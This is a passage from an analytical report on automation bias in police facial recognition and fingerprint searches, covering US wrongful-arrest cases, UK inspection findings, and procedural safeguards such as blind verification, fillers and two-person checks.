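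Algorithms are now often more accurate than the people who check them. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, participants would have raised their accuracy from 83.5 to 97.6 percent by always following the system. Teaching them to be more sceptical would probably have made them less accurate. When the photographs are clear and the system has a known record, deference is therefore the wrong thing to worry about, since, as noted earlier, the more accurate judgement should usually be followed in a disagreement.

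The objection is weaker for a police search that returns a fixed-length list, because the top candidate is always wrong if the perpetrator is missing from the database. The algorithm's verdicts that Carragher and Hancock showed participants were also final decisions, usually with a stated accuracy, whereas an investigator who sees a score of 98 from a poor image has no accuracy figure.

People may also use information that the algorithm misses. When Carragher and Hancock compared the algorithm's similarity scores with how often people judged each pair correctly, the correlation was 0.56 for matching pairs but only −0.27 for mismatches. A negative correlation is expected for mismatches because people make more errors when two strangers look alike. Matching pairs that are difficult for people tend to be difficult for the algorithm too, but there is much less overlap in which strangers they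 confuse. People may therefore be able to catch some of the algorithm's false matches, which put innocent people at risk. In the 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, averaging separate judgements by people and algorithms was more accurate than using either alone. The people in that study judged the faces without seeing the algorithm's answer, whereas Carragher and Hancock's participants saw it first and showed no such gain.

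Another objection is that the experiments mostly tested members of the public, who earned a few pounds or dollars and faced no consequences for errors. Professionals might take more care. Some evidence also suggests that face examiners are more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which would give innocent people some protection. But the passport staff who reviewed lists every day were no better than students, and wrong advice also affected Ng's professionals.

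The unrealistic error rates in some experiments could bias the results in either direction. Fysh and Bindemann's labels were wrong one time in five, and people who notice so many errors may stop relying on a system. Users of a real system may see far fewer errors, so they might be more likely to follow it when it is wrong. Mueller and colleagues added no artificial errors, so their participants had none to catch. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, an experimenter would need about 100,000 judgements to observe 100 errors, or more than 600 people judging 160 pairs each.

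## How police have acted on facial recognition matches

Real police searches produce the rare errors that are hard to collect in a laboratory. British police search their national database of custody photographs over 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. But forces often keep too few records to show what those searches led to. The public knows about the errors mainly from lawsuits, news reports and, in Britain, a recent inspection.

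### What officers may do with a match

Police forces commonly tell officers to treat a match as an investigative lead. A police order in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, calls search results "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to make their own decision about identity before acting. The order appears in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union filed for Robert Dillon, whom police arrested after a false match.

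US police need probable cause for an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person arrested committed the crime. To get a warrant, an officer swears to the facts in writing, and a judge decides whether they are enough. A match from a large database can fall well short of probable cause. Florida police share a system called FACESNXT, which holds about 40 million mugshots and driving licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. At a false match rate of one in a million, searching that many photographs would produce about 40 false candidates on average.

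According to the ACLU, the Jacksonville Beach order doesn't specify what evidence officers need before they apply for a warrant, or how to tell whether a probe image is good enough to search. An officer could glance at two photographs, decide they show the same man, and claim to have made his own decision about identity.

### Jalil Richardson

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a grocery store car park. He learned that the car was stolen and reported it. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that investigators from the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office then ran security footage through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". That number was a similarity score, not the probability that Richardson was the seller.

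Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. Police arrested him anyway, and he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

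The sheriff's office said it was "incorrect to assume" that face recognition had been the deciding factor. But Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo lineup that investigators showed to the witness and his brother. Richardson said nobody had contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida.

The software may not have been at fault. Biometric Update, citing another television station, reported that a deputy had compared the footage with a fake Georgia identity card used in the sale. It is unclear whose face was on the card. If a forger had used Richardson's photograph, a search could have correctly identified him from the card, but that would not show who sold the car.

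Something similar happened in another Jacksonville case, according to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). A man sent sexual messages to an officer posing online as a 13-year-old girl. He included photographs that he presented as himself, but he had taken them from the internet and they showed a supermarket assistant manager. A facial recognition search identified the manager, and deputies arrested him. He spent a night in jail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, and the family lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees. The match correctly identified the man in the photographs, but the deputies treated it as identifying the sender too.

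### Alain Vizcay Osorio

On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a Texas driving licence in the name of Ernesto Ramirez. The cashier thought the licence was fake and refused. A security camera recorded the man's face clearly. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* gives the plaintiff's account of the case that followed.

Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the video through face recognition software. It returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under a different name. Kilmer concluded, for reasons that remain unexplained, that the profile was also Osorio's, so he may have merged two people into one suspect. Osorio was a Black man with facial hair, like the man at the bank, but his head shape, haircut, features and complexion were different.

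Kilmer swore that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that the two men matched, but he did not mention face recognition. Osorio lived in Nebraska. Police arrested him in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in custody until he got bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

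Osorio sued Kilmer, and on 6 November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith allowed the suit to proceed. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

Kilmer had relied partly on the warrant. A valid warrant normally defeats a false arrest claim, unless the officer got it by knowingly or recklessly misleading the judge about something important. Meredith found that the allegations fit this exception, because only the "investigative tools" and the matching photographs connected Osorio with the bank. Kilmer also cited an earlier case in which an officer was not liable for failing to check information. Meredith answered that that information came from an FBI file, and that nobody had accused the officer of misleading a judge.

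Kilmer's other defence was qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. He argued that no court had yet ruled against relying on face recognition alone. Meredith found that older rulings on unreliable evidence and misleading statements were enough to establish the right, and that any reasonable officer would have seen the problem even without those rulings. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each person in the street, and then tells a judge that he used "investigative tools". Meredith accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but thought trusting either without question was much the same in principle.

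The comparison understates the software's value as evidence. A random answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, while a strong match on a clear image can be very good evidence. Meredith's point about what Kilmer left out was stronger. A judge who knew that software had picked out Osorio could have asked how strong the match was and what else Kilmer had checked.

The ruling is also provisional because Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still receive immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio claims.

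Other officers have left facial recognition searches out of their sworn statements. In 2022 a Louisiana detective got a warrant for Randal Quran Reid, who lived in Georgia, by attributing a face recognition match to "a credible source". According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*, a detective in Baton Rouge then used the same identification to get a second warrant for a similar theft. Two police agencies seemed to have identified Reid, but both were relying on one search. He spent six days in jail, and the sheriff's office later paid $200,000 to settle his lawsuit.

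### How a false match spoils a lineup

The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. The resemblance that misled the software can also mislead a witness, whose choice then looks like independent confirmation when it isn't.

In a photo lineup, the witness sees the suspect's picture among pictures of fillers, people known to be innocent whom police choose because they resemble the suspect. A suspect found through a face search is in the lineup because they resemble the perpetrator, so even an innocent suspect will usually look more like the face the witness remembers than any filler does.

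The ACLU argues in its complaint that the witness's choice "merely repeats" the match, which is true only if the witness can't tell the look-alike from the perpetrator at all. Suppose a witness picks the perpetrator from six photographs 60 percent of the time, and picks somebody 30 percent of the time when the perpetrator isn't among them. An innocent suspect who looks no more like the perpetrator than the other five people do would receive a sixth of those mistaken choices, but a look-alike might receive most of them.

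| | Ordinary innocent suspect | Look-alike from a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the witness picks the suspect if guilty | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| Chance that the witness picks the suspect if innocent | 5 percent | 25 percent |
| Likelihood ratio of the choice | 12 | 2.4 |
| Probability of guilt after the choice, if it was 31 percent before | 84 percent | 52 percent |

The 31 percent starting point comes from the earlier example of searching a million people. With these invented but plausible numbers, the witness's choice is still evidence, but much weaker than an officer would expect from a lineup.

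A second witness may make the officer even more overconfident. If two witnesses pick the suspect and the officer gives each choice a likelihood ratio of 12, the probability of guilt seems to be over 98 percent. With a ratio of 2.4 for each, it is 72 percent. Even that is too high if the same thing misled both witnesses.

In Dillon's case, police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to the complaint, the facial recognition search probably used phone photographs of a computer screen showing security footage. A sergeant reported a "93% match" to Dillon, who lived over 300 miles away. The restaurant's manager then picked him from six photographs and wrote that she was 100 percent sure. She had described the man as a regular customer, which should have raised doubts about a suspect who lived so far away, though it might also have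 made her choice seem especially reliable, since people are far better at recognising familiar faces. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Dillon's lawyer produced evidence that Dillon had been at work that day, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

A court may still accept a lineup based on a facial recognition search as grounds for arrest. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. They had put her photograph in a lineup because of a facial recognition search, and the victim picked it. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that a federal judge called the arrest troubling in August 2025 but dismissed her lawsuit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

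This ruling is compatible with Meredith's, since the Detroit officer had a witness and Kilmer allegedly had none. But together the rulings give officers an incentive to show a match to a witness, because doing so may protect them from a lawsuit even when the match is false and the witness's choice adds little evidence. Detroit police have since stopped making arrests based on lineups that come from a face search.

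### The police side

Police leaders mostly defend the rule and blame officers who break it. T.K. Waters, the sheriff of Jacksonville, said he would probably kick a detective out of his office for offering him a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACESNXT, says results are never "matches" and calls the failure to investigate them "a people problem". But the "93% match" in Dillon's case came from one of Waters's sergeants, and the ACLU alleges he sent it without any warning about its limits.

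Searches also help police catch dangerous people. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) describes how South Wales Police caught Craig Walters, who had followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. They used face recognition on images from security cameras, including one on the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He received a life sentence. The same force found that identifications took about fourteen days without face recognition and typically minutes with it, but these figures don't show how many of the identifications were correct.

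Most searches concern lesser crimes. News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* reports that police in Middleburg Heights, Ohio, a suburb of 15,000 people, made 1,377 searches in 2025, mostly for theft. The police chief, Robert Swanson, said the results were "not evidence" and only gave officers direction. In a shoplifting case he considered a success, officers compared the result with a driving licence photograph. They arrested the man two weeks later, after, by their account, he returned to the shop in the same clothes. The clothes, unlike a lineup identification, were evidence that did not depend on his face.

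Police can also lose evidence in court by hiding a facial recognition search. In a Cleveland murder case, detectives used a facial recognition hit to get a search warrant but, according to a defence lawyer, did not properly disclose the hit. The court excluded the evidence they found with the warrant. Nobody has shown that the software picked the wrong man, so the secrecy may have damaged a sound investigation.

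### What British inspectors found

In November 2026 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published a report on retrospective facial recognition, in which police search for a face after an incident. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls the technology a valuable tool when police use it appropriately. The technology also lets police identify suspects without routinely publishing their pictures. But some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match.

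Inspectors had visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency that spring. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes their finding that some investigators did not know results were "intelligence rather than evidence". In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the technology and acted inappropriately as a result. This is better evidence than a list of lawsuits because the inspectors chose where to look without waiting for a wrongful arrest, though it gives no rate for how often officers made these mistakes.

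The Home Office surveyed 779 users of the Police National Database at about the same time. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, about a third wrongly thought that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year.

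Thirteen percent of eligible users responded, so the true share could be quite different. The true share would be higher if officers interested in the technology were more likely to answer. The survey also tested whether officers knew a rule, not whether they followed it. An officer who is unsure of a match's legal status may still make further inquiries out of habit, and one who knows the rule may ignore it.

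Each force must audit 1 percent of its searches, so forces should be able to find out more from their own files. Figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, quoted by LBC, show that few could.

| Result of the audit requirement | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
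| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |

Of the 43 forces, 31 could not show that they had checked enough of their searches. Forces also generally could not show that face recognition had improved their performance. Inspectors could not establish whether the national algorithm's higher false positive rates for some demographic groups had led to wrongful arrests. The chiefs' council said it was already working on training, oversight and performance monitoring.

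### What the wrongful arrests prove

The American cases show that officers who are told to treat a match as a lead sometimes still arrest people on little evidence beyond the match. The cases can't establish how often this happens.

The number of known wrongful arrests is a minimum, because some people may never learn that a facial recognition search led police to them, especially if the sworn statement mentions only "a credible source". Wilkins reports in *Police Use of Facial Recognition Backfires Spectacularly* that a Washington Post investigation in January 2025 found at least eight wrongful arrests. By July 2026 the ACLU had counted 15, including Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom officers arrested in July 2025 at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota. Some of the increase comes from older arrests that only later became public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021,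 but her case did not become public until April 2026.

The number of searches that caused no harm is also unknown, because nobody publishes a national count of searches for the United States. British police make over 300,000 searches a year. At that volume, one wrongful arrest per 10,000 searches would mean about 30 a year, while one per million would mean about one every three years. A list of 15 American cases is consistent with a very wide range of wrongful arrest rates.

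The cases reach the news only after an officer has accepted a wrong candidate, so they leave out officers who rejected one. They will therefore make officers look deferential even if officers usually overrule the software when they should. Counting searches would not be enough to correct for this and measure automation bias.

The details of a case can sometimes help separate automation bias from ordinary bad police work. If an officer explains away good evidence that the software is wrong, too much trust in the software is a plausible cause. The arrest of Jason Killinger in Reno, Nevada, may be the best example. A casino's face recognition system had flagged him as a man the casino had banned, but his driving licence gave a different identity. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the arresting officer suggested Killinger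 might have had an accomplice at the state's licensing department. A detective later watched footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. The FBI's examiners had similarly explained away differences between Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint and the one from Madrid.

Other explanations are also possible in this case. A former security guard at the casino swore that up to half of the system's alerts were false and that staff joked about it. The security director put the figure at about 10 percent. The guard also described minimal training and constant pressure to make arrests. Guards who joked about the system probably didn't trust it too much, so if they acted on its alerts anyway, pressure is the more likely reason. The police officer may have known much less about the system's record of false alerts.

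Haste does not explain every case. According to the complaint in Dillon's case, the investigation was inactive for over six months before the officer asked for a warrant. He had time to compare Dillon's scarred face with the footage or ask McDonald's who had placed the order. He may have been overworked, badly supervised or convinced that he had the right man. He had also checked number plate cameras and found no trace of Dillon's vehicles in the county that week, but he left this out of his warrant application. This was weak evidence of innocence, since Dillon could have travelled another way, but the judge should have known about it.

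The officer's reason for hiding the search itself is less clear. He called the match "a credible source", which suggests that he expected a judge to object. He may have doubted that the match proved identity, or he may have trusted it but expected that the judge would not. He may also have been following local habit.

Comparing these arrests with ones that began with a human source would help show whether the software made a difference. Suppose an anonymous caller had named a man who lived 400 miles away. If the same detectives would have put his photograph in a lineup and arrested him just as readily, the problem would be that they give too much weight to any first suspect. That would fit the experiments in which people followed advice about equally whether it came from a person or a machine. If they would have checked his alibi after a phone call but not after a match, the software would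 be the better explanation.

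## Which safeguards reduce undue deference

Most safeguards against undue deference limit the influence of an earlier answer, whether it came from software or a person. Police forces and laboratories can therefore use them without first settling whether the software causes the deference or people give too much weight to any first suspect. Few of these safeguards have been tested directly on fingerprint or face searches, and some that make a person's judgement more independent may also make it less accurate.

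### Recording a judgement first

In linear sequential unmasking, an examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records what it shows before seeing any known person's print. *Biased and Biasing* explains that this order makes the examiner reason from the evidence rather than from the suspect. It also says the FBI laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because of the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case. Had the first examiner in that case, Terry Green, worked this way, the file would have shown that he changed his reading of the print after seeing Mayfield's, though the method would not have stopped him from changing it.

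*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general, because the order in which people receive information can change what they decide. CSAFE (2025) lists three criteria for managing information under the expanded method: how strongly it might push an analyst towards a conclusion, how much its meaning varies between analysts, and how essential it is to the task. Kukucka (2022) recommended starting with the most relevant, most objective and least biasing information.

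These criteria conflict for a match score. The score is relevant and the software produces the same number for everyone, which are reasons to show it early, but it can also sway the examiner, which is a reason to show it late. Anyone using the method therefore also has to decide which consideration matters more.

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes how the Dutch national police have built unmasking into their AFIS. An examiner marks each feature of the latent print in green, yellow or red, for high, moderate or low confidence. The known print appears only after the examiner has locked these markings. The examiner then uses blue for any feature noticed with the known print's help, so a reader of the file can see how much of the match depends on such features. Some blue features will be real, since a clear print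 can help an examiner make sense of a smudged one. A laboratory that banned them would probably miss more true matches.

The evidence for unmasking comes mostly from experiments showing that context can change examiners' judgements. These experiments do not show how many errors a locked record prevents. The method also takes time, and it is harder to apply to faces than to fingerprints because a written list of features probably describes a face less completely than a map of minutiae describes a fingerprint.

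### Checking without knowing the first answer

In blind verification, a second examiner compares the same images without knowing what the first one concluded. Kukucka cited a 2020 study by Mattijssen and colleagues in which verifiers who knew the first conclusion disagreed with it 12.5 percent of the time, while blind verifiers disagreed 42.3 percent of the time. If both groups had similar cases, many of the verifiers who knew the first conclusion must have agreed with conclusions they would not have reached alone. The study concerned firearms evidence rather than fingerprints, and a disagreement does not show which examiner was wrong.

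In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) compared different examiners' separate judgments of the same fingerprint pairs to estimate how often a blind second examiner would catch an error. The second examiner would have contradicted 81 percent of false exclusions, though sometimes only by calling the comparison inconclusive. When 72 examiners were given some of the same pairs again after about seven months, they repeated 30 percent of their false exclusions and none of the four false identifications. A different examiner therefore seems a somewhat better check than the same one on another day, although the same examiner looking again would still have caught most of these errors.

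The benefit is smaller when prints from different people look very similar. In the Chinese proficiency test described earlier, 28.1 percent of agencies wrongly declared a match on the harder of two close non-matches. If two agencies chosen at random had judged that pair independently, both would have been wrong about 8 percent of the time (0.281 × 0.281). A verifier who always agreed with the first conclusion would have left the risk at 28.1 percent.

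Requiring two people to agree also loses true matches. In the 2025 study by Hicklin and colleagues, examiners identified 62.6 percent of the same-finger pairs. If examiners' failures were unrelated, two examiners would both identify only 39 percent of those pairs. The real figure would be higher, since a badly smudged print is hard for everyone, but it couldn't exceed 62.6 percent.

In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) argue that laboratories should abandon verification by people who know the first answer, because it tends to reinforce errors while looking like corroboration, and that researchers urgently need to measure how well blind verification works. The estimates above come from firearms cases and from separate examinations, not from trials of blind verification on search results.

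Blinding can also be incomplete. In the Dutch system, a print enters the queue for full comparison only after an earlier examiner has reported a hit. The next examiners don't see that opinion, but they could infer it from the print being in the queue. A laboratory could prevent this by adding pairs that nobody had declared a match.

### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

Software could hide the match scores and show the candidates in random order, so that examiners have no ranking to follow. This is still a proposal. Gibb and Riemen wrote that the Dutch police were considering it but that it needed more research. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recommends the same for faces as the most cautious approach, but overstates Gibb and Riemen's position by presenting them as advocates of it.

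Experiments so far give little support for hiding scores or shuffling candidate lists. Random scores did not change whom participants identified in Stewart and Kukucka's study, and shuffled AFIS lists were associated with more missed matches in one of Dror and Wertheim's experiments but not in another. Shuffling might work better if examiners were told about it, because they would then have no reason to hurry through the lower half of the list.

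Shuffling would take more time in laboratories where examiners stop at the first match. Gibb and Riemen give the example of an algorithm that puts 95 percent of its hits in first place. Suppose the list has 20 candidates and the other hits are spread evenly over the remaining places. An examiner who works down the ranking would reach the right person after 1.5 comparisons on average, against 10.5 on a shuffled list. When the right person is missing, both lists take 20 comparisons. If that happens in half of searches, shuffling increases the number of comparisons by about 42 percent. Laboratories that already require a decision on every candidate would need no extra comparisons.

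Stewart and Kukucka also suggested two measures from research on eyewitness lineups. The software could remind users that the perpetrator may not be on the list, and show the candidates one at a time so that people don't choose the closest match by default. A reminder might just make people more reluctant to choose anyone, which would protect innocent people but let more perpetrators go unidentified.

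### Adding people known to be innocent

A candidate list resembles a lineup in which everyone is a suspect, so nobody can tell when a user has chosen wrongly. Stewart and Kukucka quote a description of such a lineup as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". They propose adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it happened. If a user picks one of these fillers, the laboratory knows the choice was a mistake.

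Fillers also protect an innocent suspect because some mistaken choices will fall on them instead. An examiner who wrongly picks one of four equally similar prints will pick the suspect's only a quarter of the time. But hand-picked fillers would rarely look as similar as the candidates from a search. One solution would be to find fillers by running the same search on a separate database of people who had died before the crime.

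If that database were about as large and varied as the real one, fillers could also measure errors in casework, where the true answer is usually unknown. Suppose each list contained ten candidates and ten equally similar fillers, and examiners picked a filler in 3 percent of searches. They would probably also pick a wrong candidate in about 3 percent.

The best evidence on fillers, the 2025 filler-control experiment, does not support one of their supposed benefits, since the feedback they gave students did not cure overconfidence. This result does not count against using fillers to detect errors or to draw mistaken choices away from a suspect. Their drawbacks include longer lists, which have led to more errors in face searches, and the work of collecting suitable images.

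### One search under two procedures

Suppose a burglar leaves a smudged print on a window frame. The AFIS ranks a man with a burglary conviction first, but the print isn't his. The table compares how this case would proceed under an ordinary procedure and a protected one. The protected procedure combines Dutch practice with the proposals for hidden scores, shuffled lists, fillers and delayed disclosure.

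| Step | Ordinary procedure | Protected procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Search | An examiner marks nine minutiae and starts the search. | A first examiner starts the search and does not see the results. |
| Candidate list | The same examiner sees 20 ranked prints with names, records and scores. | A second examiner sees 20 candidates and four fillers in random order, without names, records or scores. |
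| First decision | The examiner opens the top print, finds two more minutiae that fit it, and records an identification. | The second examiner records a decision on all 24 prints and makes the same mistake. |
| Verification | A colleague sees the marked prints and the conclusion, and records agreement. | Two more examiners separately mark the latent print and lock their markings. Each then sees the man's print. One records an identification, with two minutiae in blue, and the other records an inconclusive result. |
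| Score | Both examiners already know it. | The examiners now see the rank and score. They may revise their conclusions, but the original ones stay on file. |
| Report | The detective receives a verified identification. | Three further examiners discuss the print and cannot agree, so the detective receives an inconclusive result. |

The protected procedure puts the disagreement in the case file, although it does not prevent the first mistake, and both blind examiners might have repeated it. In the ordinary procedure, the colleague might have had the same doubts but kept quiet, perhaps because the first examiner was senior. Gibb and Riemen describe examiners who tell their verifier that a case is an easy identification.

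The Dutch procedure can involve eight examiners. Before the final three-person stage, the police ask the forensic unit whether it is needed. Often it isn't, because other prints have already identified the same person. The system also hides names from examiners and sends each print to examiners outside the region where the crime took place.

Gibb and Riemen do not report error rates from before and after these changes. They say that error rates in Dutch casework are similar to those in the FBI's 2011 study. This comparison doesn't show whether the safeguards have reduced errors, because the Dutch casework may be harder and errors in casework are difficult to count. Riemen also manages the Dutch system, so this is an insider's account.

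### Training with a machine that fails

Telling people to check the machine has limited effect, so researchers in Berlin let them experience its failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. They warned all 24 students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss faults during training.

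| Error in the later test | Warned only | Warned and saw missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22.2 percent | 18.2 percent |

The training greatly reduced omission errors at first, but most of the other students then learned the same lesson from a single failure during the test. The training did nothing to prevent commission errors. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74 percent of all students followed it, with similar rates in the two groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, by contrast, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor more closely for missed alarms.

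Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, then tested how students responded to wrong diagnoses in a larger experiment with 88 participants. Nine of the students who had not yet seen the aid fail (20.4 percent) followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with two of those who had seen it give one earlier (4.5 percent). Because these counts are so small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Whether students had seen 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

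Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to discover the error. Four of the five seemed to have looked at the contradictory readings without properly taking them in. Requiring examiners to open every candidate on a list could fail in the same way.

These experiments suggest that training for fingerprint and face examiners should include both kinds of failure. Some practice lists should put a close non-match first and omit the right person. Others should rank the right person low or give them a weak score. Whether the benefit would last is unclear, since the students' test sessions took two hours at most, while examiners may go months between serious software errors.

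Such training could also cause disuse. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, one early failure reduced students' trust in the aid, and it stayed below the other group's even after 15 correct diagnoses. An examiner who had practised with a system that failed in a fifth of cases might trust a much better one too little.

Training can reduce automation bias, but it cannot replace other checks. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, which is too pessimistic if it means they have no effect. In an experiment that Manzey co-authored the same year, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses from an aid made fewer commission errors, but some still followed it.

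Holding people accountable for accuracy has a similarly mixed record, with clearer benefits for students than for airline pilots. It requires few resources, but its form probably matters. If examiners expect to be punished for wrongly overruling software but not for wrongly following it, accountability will encourage deference. Gibb and Riemen warn that examiners who fear losing their certification or jobs may also hide mistakes, and recommend the approach of aviation investigators, who look for causes without assigning blame.

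### The dispute over valid scores

Hiding a calibrated score removes evidence, though hiding a meaningless one does no harm. Carragher and Hancock's participants made more accurate decisions when they could see an accurate algorithm's verdict.

The argument for hiding the score is that an examiner who has seen it can no longer give an independent opinion. An investigating officer may then count the score twice, once directly and once through the examiner's opinion. The two sides disagree partly because they have different aims. Showing the score may help the examiner make the best single decision, but hiding it makes the examiner's opinion more useful to someone who already has the score.

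Delayed disclosure is a compromise in which the examiner records a decision before seeing the score and may then revise it, with both versions kept on file. Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that this would not necessarily prevent bias, but it would make sudden changes of mind visible.

In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, people recorded an answer before seeing the algorithm's output, and the output improved their answers. But the experiment included no wrong advice and no group that saw the output from the start, so it did not test whether answering first helps. The soldier experiments suggest a possible drawback, since most students who answered first later rejected a much better detector. An examiner who has committed to a conclusion may likewise stick to it despite an accurate score.

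Another option is to keep the score from the examiner and let a formula combine the two judgements. If LR stands for likelihood ratio, the formula is

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + w₁ × log(LR of the score) + w₂ × log(LR of the examiner's rating).

The weights w₁ and w₂ are both 1 if the software and the examiner make errors independently, and usually lower if the same images tend to cause errors in both. Suppose the odds before either judgement are 1 to 100, the score has a likelihood ratio of 50, and the examiner's rating has a likelihood ratio of 10.

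| How the examiner reached the rating | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a true match |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the software | 500 | 83 percent |
| Separately, but with overlapping errors (both weights 0.7) | about 77 | 44 percent |
| By copying the software | 50 | 33 percent |

An officer who assumed independence would report 83 percent in all three cases. To find the right weights, researchers would have to test the software and the examiners on the same pairs of images, in conditions like those of the case.

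Some evidence supports using a formula to combine an examiner's judgement with a score the examiner hasn't seen. Phillips and colleagues found that averaging separate human and machine judgements of faces was more accurate than either alone, but they tested pairs of faces rather than the look-alikes that a large search returns. The formula also requires examiners to give graded ratings instead of verdicts, and a court might object to a conclusion that no witness personally reached. Still, this approach avoids the main objection to hiding a score, because the score contributes to the final decision without influencing the examiner.

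### Rules about arrests and human checks

In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested for theft after a face search. A security contractor had picked him from a photo lineup, though she had seen the theft only on video. Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone solely because of a face search or a lineup that followed directly from one. They need independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold such a lineup.

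In the earlier example of a search among a million people, a candidate had a 31 percent chance of being the perpetrator, and a lineup that included a look-alike raised this to only 52 percent. Suppose detectives first discover that the candidate's phone was near the shop at the time, and that this is 20 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The probability rises to 90 percent before any witness sees his photograph. Requiring such evidence before a lineup can work even if everyone who looks at the faces defers to the software, because the evidence doesn't depend on his face. However, police will have to drop some correct leads for lack of other evidence. Known wrongful arrests are too few to show how much the rule has helped.

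Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This two-person rule does not apply to systems that only confirm a claimed identity. EU or national law can also exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it considers the rule disproportionate, which could cover many of the searches discussed here. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

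Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The Berlin students had heard that the aid could fail, and many followed it anyway. However, explaining automation bias reduced commission errors in one of Skitka's experiments. Article 14's requirement for two people is more promising, but it does not require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer or the score.

Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* describes a planned British law on police use of face recognition. Police would have to show that their use of it was proportionate and based on intelligence, and provide independent test results showing that the software was not biased by age, gender or race. An independent body would oversee the technology and could pause its use. Members of the public who took part in a consultation also asked for regular audits and special training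 in handling misidentifications. The plans mainly concern when police may use the software and how well it performs, and the announcement did not set out a procedure for the officer who checks a match.

### When the required checker defers

The same search example shows how much a required check depends on the checker. A hundred searches produced about 45 right candidates and 100 wrong ones. Suppose that a careful checker rejects 80 percent of the wrong candidates and 10 percent of the right ones, and that two careful checkers make mistakes independently.

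| Who checks | Right candidates left | Wrong candidates left | Share who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or people who always defer | 45 | 100 | 31 percent |
| One person who defers half the time | 43 | 60 | 42 percent |
| One careful person | 41 | 20 | 67 percent |
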